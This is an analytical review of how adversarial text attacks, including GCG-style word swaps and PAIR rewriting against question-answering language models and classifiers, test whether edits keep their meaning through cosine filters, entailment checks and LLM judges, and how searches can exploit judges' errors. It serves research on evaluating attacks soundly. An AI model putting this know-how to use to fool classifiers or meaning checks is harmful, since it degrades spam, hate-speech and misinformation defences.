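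A checker that resembles the victim can also reject edits that expose the victim's mistakes. Suppose both models have learned from reviews that "flick" is a more negative word than "film". Replacing "film" with "flick" might fool the victim, but it would also move the SPE vector, so the filter might reject a good adversarial example. This is a prediction based on how SPE works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

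### Training on negation and hedging

Contrastive training teaches an encoder from texts instead of class labels. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues used it in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, where GPT-3.5 wrote four negated and two hedged versions of each original sentence. For a sentence about a plane flying in the clouds, the negations included "is not flying" and "is grounded". The second is close to what an antonym attack does. A hedge adds a word or phrase such as "reportedly".

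After discarding versions that differed too much from the original, they had 31,000 sentences. Each gives eight triples of an original q, a hedged version p⁺ and a negated version p⁻, or 248,000 in all. For each original, training minimises

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

where sim is the cosine and the sum covers the negated versions. With a single negation, cosines of 0.9 for the hedge and 0.8 for the negation give a loss of 0.64. Lowering the second cosine to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.40, so training pushes the negation away from the original.

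Truong and colleagues applied this to all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders that failed Chiang and Lee's test.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR, search with contradictory queries (guessing gives 25) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of four negation benchmarks | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| General search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

The encoder's overall performance fell only slightly, but it became noticeably worse at ordinary search. None of these benchmarks contains adversarial word swaps, so they don't measure how well the encoder would work as an attack's filter.

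The training also determines what counts as the same meaning. It uses "I will probably go to school" as a positive example for "I will go to school" because the hedged sentence is closer to the original than the negation is. This is sensible for ranking the three sentences, but a filter has to accept or reject each edit, and this one learned to place a weaker claim near a stronger one. It might easily accept an attack that changed "will" to "may" in a news item, but this has not been tested.

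### Entailment in both directions

A checker can also ask whether each text follows from the other. For an original x and an edited text x', the edit passes if

x ⇒ x' and x' ⇒ x

The test must check implication in both directions. "A girl is running" implies "a kid is running", so a one-way test could accept replacing "girl" with "kid", which Jin and colleagues list among TextFooler's mistakes. The reverse implication fails because the kid might be a boy. The two-way test also rejects some harmless swaps, such as "good" for "great" in a film review, because a good film needn't be great, though many readers would accept either word.

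*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, August 2026) tested this kind of filter on word swaps. The attacks targeted language models that answer questions from supplied documents. They could change only the question and succeeded if the answer was no longer faithful to the document.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decides whether the original and edited questions are equivalent. A question can't be true or false, so the prompt has to define entailment between questions. The edited question must not add irrelevant information or leave out anything important, and it must have the same correct answer. If one question asks for percentages and the other for ratios, they aren't equivalent. The model returns true or false with a brief reason.

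Some attacks try thousands of edits, too many to send to a language model. For these attacks, Sharma and colleagues filter the edits by sentence-vector cosine during the search and apply the entailment test only to the final result. One such attack, adapted from an attack called GCG, replaces words in the question with BERT's predictions. The table shows its success rate against two small models before and after the entailment test.

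| Minimum cosine | Gemma 3 1B, before | Gemma 3 1B, after | Llama 3.2 1B, before | Llama 3.2 1B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 14.3% | 100% | 8.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

At every cosine threshold, the entailment test rejected at least three quarters of the edits that had seemed to work. The paper's "rejection rate" is lower in some rows because it subtracts one success rate from the other instead of dividing. The high rates in the "before" columns are less impressive than they look, because the search pushes the model towards "Unable to answer", a response that a garbled question can easily produce.

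Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.99 because it left the most successes after the entailment test. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions, so each "after" figure represents zero to three edits, and the best threshold could easily change with another sample. The more reliable finding is that most edits with a cosine of 0.99 or higher still failed the entailment test.

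### Language models as judges

An early example, *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), used GPT-4 alongside human raters to evaluate finished word-level attacks. Newer attacks also use a language model during the search. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana and colleagues ask a model to score how similar the original and edited texts are, from 1 to 10. If the score is below a threshold, the attacking model gets it as feedback and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

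A language model can detect opposites that older measures miss. In one test pair, one sentence describes a project as "a complete success, exceeding all expectations" and the other describes it as "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". BERTScore gave the pair 0.96 and USE gave it 0.82, while GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10.

The same score can mean different things for different models. Llama 3 70B scored dissimilar texts 1 or 2 and similar ones 6 or more, and never used 3, 4 or 5, so Sultana and colleagues set its threshold at 6. They chose 7 for GPT-4o. They also compared the attack's success rates at thresholds of 5 and 7.

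| Dataset | GPT-4o, at 5 | GPT-4o, at 7 | Llama 3 70B, at 5 | Llama 3 70B, at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| False political claims | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

As expected, the success rate fell at the stricter threshold in five of the eight comparisons. It rose slightly in two, which Sultana and colleagues attribute to variation in the models' output. In the remaining case, the false political claims with Llama 3, every attack succeeded at both thresholds. Either the attack easily kept the meaning, or the checker gave high scores too readily. Some evidence in the paper supports the second explanation, as the Llama checker gave high scores to short messages that kept only fragments of the original, and some fake-news edits that inserted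 fictional scenarios also scored highly.

Sultana and colleagues also defend an edit that turned a vague "customer service announcement" into a notice about changes to the recipient's monthly bill. The edited message still serves the attacker because it gets the recipient to call the spammer's number. They count its USE score of 0.29 as a failure of USE. But the low score is reasonable if USE is meant to measure whether the two messages say the same thing, since the edit invents a subscription, a start date and a billing change.

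Older similarity scores are still used alongside the new judges. In *LBA*, a July paper on attacks with access only to the victim model's predicted label, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) guide the search with USE similarity and also use it to report the results. They then ask GPT-4o to label each edited text and to say whether it can fully understand the text. The table gives the results for their attack on BERT with the smallest query budget.

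| Dataset | USE similarity | GPT-4o correct on originals | GPT-4o gives edited text the original's correct label | Edited text fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.85 | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG-News | 0.85 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 0.93 | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 0.97 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

The short film reviews and the news items have the same USE similarity, but GPT-4o's labels changed far more often on the reviews. If GPT-4o mislabels edited reviews as often as originals, the attack reversed the opinion in about 30% of the short reviews. Results were similar in a separate human test with a larger query budget, where ten volunteers gave the correct original label to 70.4% of the edited short reviews and 90.6% of the long ones.

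Guo and colleagues take a high rate of consistent labels as a sign that the meaning is preserved, but an edit can change the facts of a text without changing its label. The check would also fail completely if GPT-4o were the victim model, because every successful attack would, by definition, have changed the label GPT-4o assigns. The comprehension figures are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of the unedited texts GPT-4o fully understood.

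### What agreement with people means

Sharma and colleagues checked their judge against two annotators, who applied the same criteria to 150 random examples from different attacks, models and datasets. On semantic equivalence, Cohen's kappa was 0.680 between the judge and one annotator, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two annotators.

Kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance:

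κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each gave the same proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. The paper doesn't print the counts for its first annotator, but the counts below reproduce all its published figures for that comparison.

| | Annotator: equivalent | Annotator: not equivalent |
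|---|---|---|
| **Judge: equivalent** | 66 | 15 |
| **Judge: not equivalent** | 9 | 60 |

The judge and the annotator agree on 126 of 150 pairs, so p_o is 0.84. The judge labels 54% of the pairs "equivalent" and the annotator 50%, so p_e = 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

The correction for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several language models to judge whether an AI system has failed a test, reports that two judges agreed on 86.7% of cases. Both answered "fail" nearly every time, so chance alone would have produced 87.3% agreement, and their kappa was −0.05. A checker that rejected every edit could likewise agree with people most of the time if most edits were bad.

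In Sharma and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The three kappas are statistically indistinguishable, since each has a standard error of roughly 0.06 with 150 examples.

A judge can score higher than 0.634, the annotators' kappa with each other. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that half the pairs are equivalent, and that each annotator errs independently on a share e of the pairs. The annotators' kappa with each other is then (1 − 2e)², and a perfect judge's kappa with either annotator is 1 − 2e. If the annotators' kappa is 0.634, the perfect judge's is its square root, about 0.80. Under these assumptions, a judge can't be expected to reach 1, but one that scores 0.65 can still improve. If the annotators disagree because one has a stricter idea of equivalence, however, some pairs have no agreed answer,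 and a score is hard to interpret unless the study specifies whose standard it uses.

Targets don't carry over from one task to another, either. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of 54 language-model judges on a different task, people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.801, and 27 of the judges reached the top tier, which required human-level agreement. A kappa of 0.68 would be poor there. The kind of kappa also matters. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.79 for a judge that scores how far five answers share a meaning. The judge's scores matched the experts' exactly in only 66% of cases, but weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the 0.79 isn't comparable with the 0.68 for yes-or-no verdicts.

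Even a judge that is as reliable as a person may be a weak filter. In the reconstructed counts, the judge accepted 20% (15 of 75) of the pairs that the annotator rejected. (If the paper's precision and recall refer to "not equivalent" verdicts, the figure is 12%.) In the GCG test, between 0% and 20% of attacks still counted as successes after the entailment check. A judge that wrongly accepts 20% of pairs with different meanings could produce similar results even if every edit had changed the meaning. Garbled questions are probably easier to reject than the average pair in the validation sample, so some of the surviving edits may well preserve the meaning, but the success rates alone aren't enough to establish this.

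The risk is greater when the search uses the judge's verdicts. In PAIR, another attack that Sharma and colleagues test, a language model repeatedly rewrites the question and loses a large part of its reward whenever the judge labels the new version as not equivalent. This search can exploit the judge's errors, and agreement on a random sample doesn't measure how often it does.

### Changes that remain hard to judge

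Some changes of degree can affect whether a claim is true. One of Sultana and colleagues' examples is the false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. The attack changed this to say that he "supported" it. Both sentences are about the same man and loan, but the second makes a much weaker claim, which could be true even though the first is false, so a classifier that no longer labels it false might be right.

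Connotation causes a similar problem in hate-speech detection. One edit replaced an insulting word for a woman with "this person". The attack's instructions were to keep the original meaning but remove the offensive language, yet offensiveness is what the classifier is supposed to detect. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many of the edited texts seem less aggressive, so some of the 96.8% success rate for GPT-4o on hate speech may come from texts that are no longer offensive. Subtler edits, such as replacing "stingy" with "thrifty", could pass an entailment test because both words describe the same behaviour. No study here tests such pairs separately.

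Changes in what a sentence implies without stating are even harder to detect. "She managed to finish" suggests that finishing was difficult, while "She finished" doesn't, although the two sentences are always true or false together. These studies also didn't test how judges handle this kind of swap.

Sometimes the difference in meaning depends on facts outside the two texts. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, the edit changes the question "What was the initial suspected cause of the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" to ask for the "leading theory" of what triggered it. According to the supplied document, experts first suspected one fault and an official agency later blamed another. The original question therefore has a clear answer but the edited one arguably doesn't, so a model that replied "Unable to answer" may not have made a mistake. The judge's prompt contains only the two questions,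 which might pass as paraphrases, so the judge can't detect the difference without the document.

A judge may make the same mistakes as the victim model. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was both the judge and one of the victims. They found no sign that it favoured its own answers when it judged faithfulness, but they report no similar check for its judgements of equivalence.

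In Sultana and colleagues' main tests, a single model served as attacker, victim and checker. When GPT-4o replaced Llama 3 70B as attacker and checker, with Llama still the victim, the attack success rate fell on all five datasets, for example from 100% to 61% for the false political claims and from 86% to 53% for toxic comments. The drop could mean that Llama had been accepting bad edits that also fooled it as a classifier. But the attacker and the threshold changed along with the checker, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three changes. To measure how much the shared model matters, a study could keep the attack fixed, change only the checker and have people rate the edits that each checker accepted.
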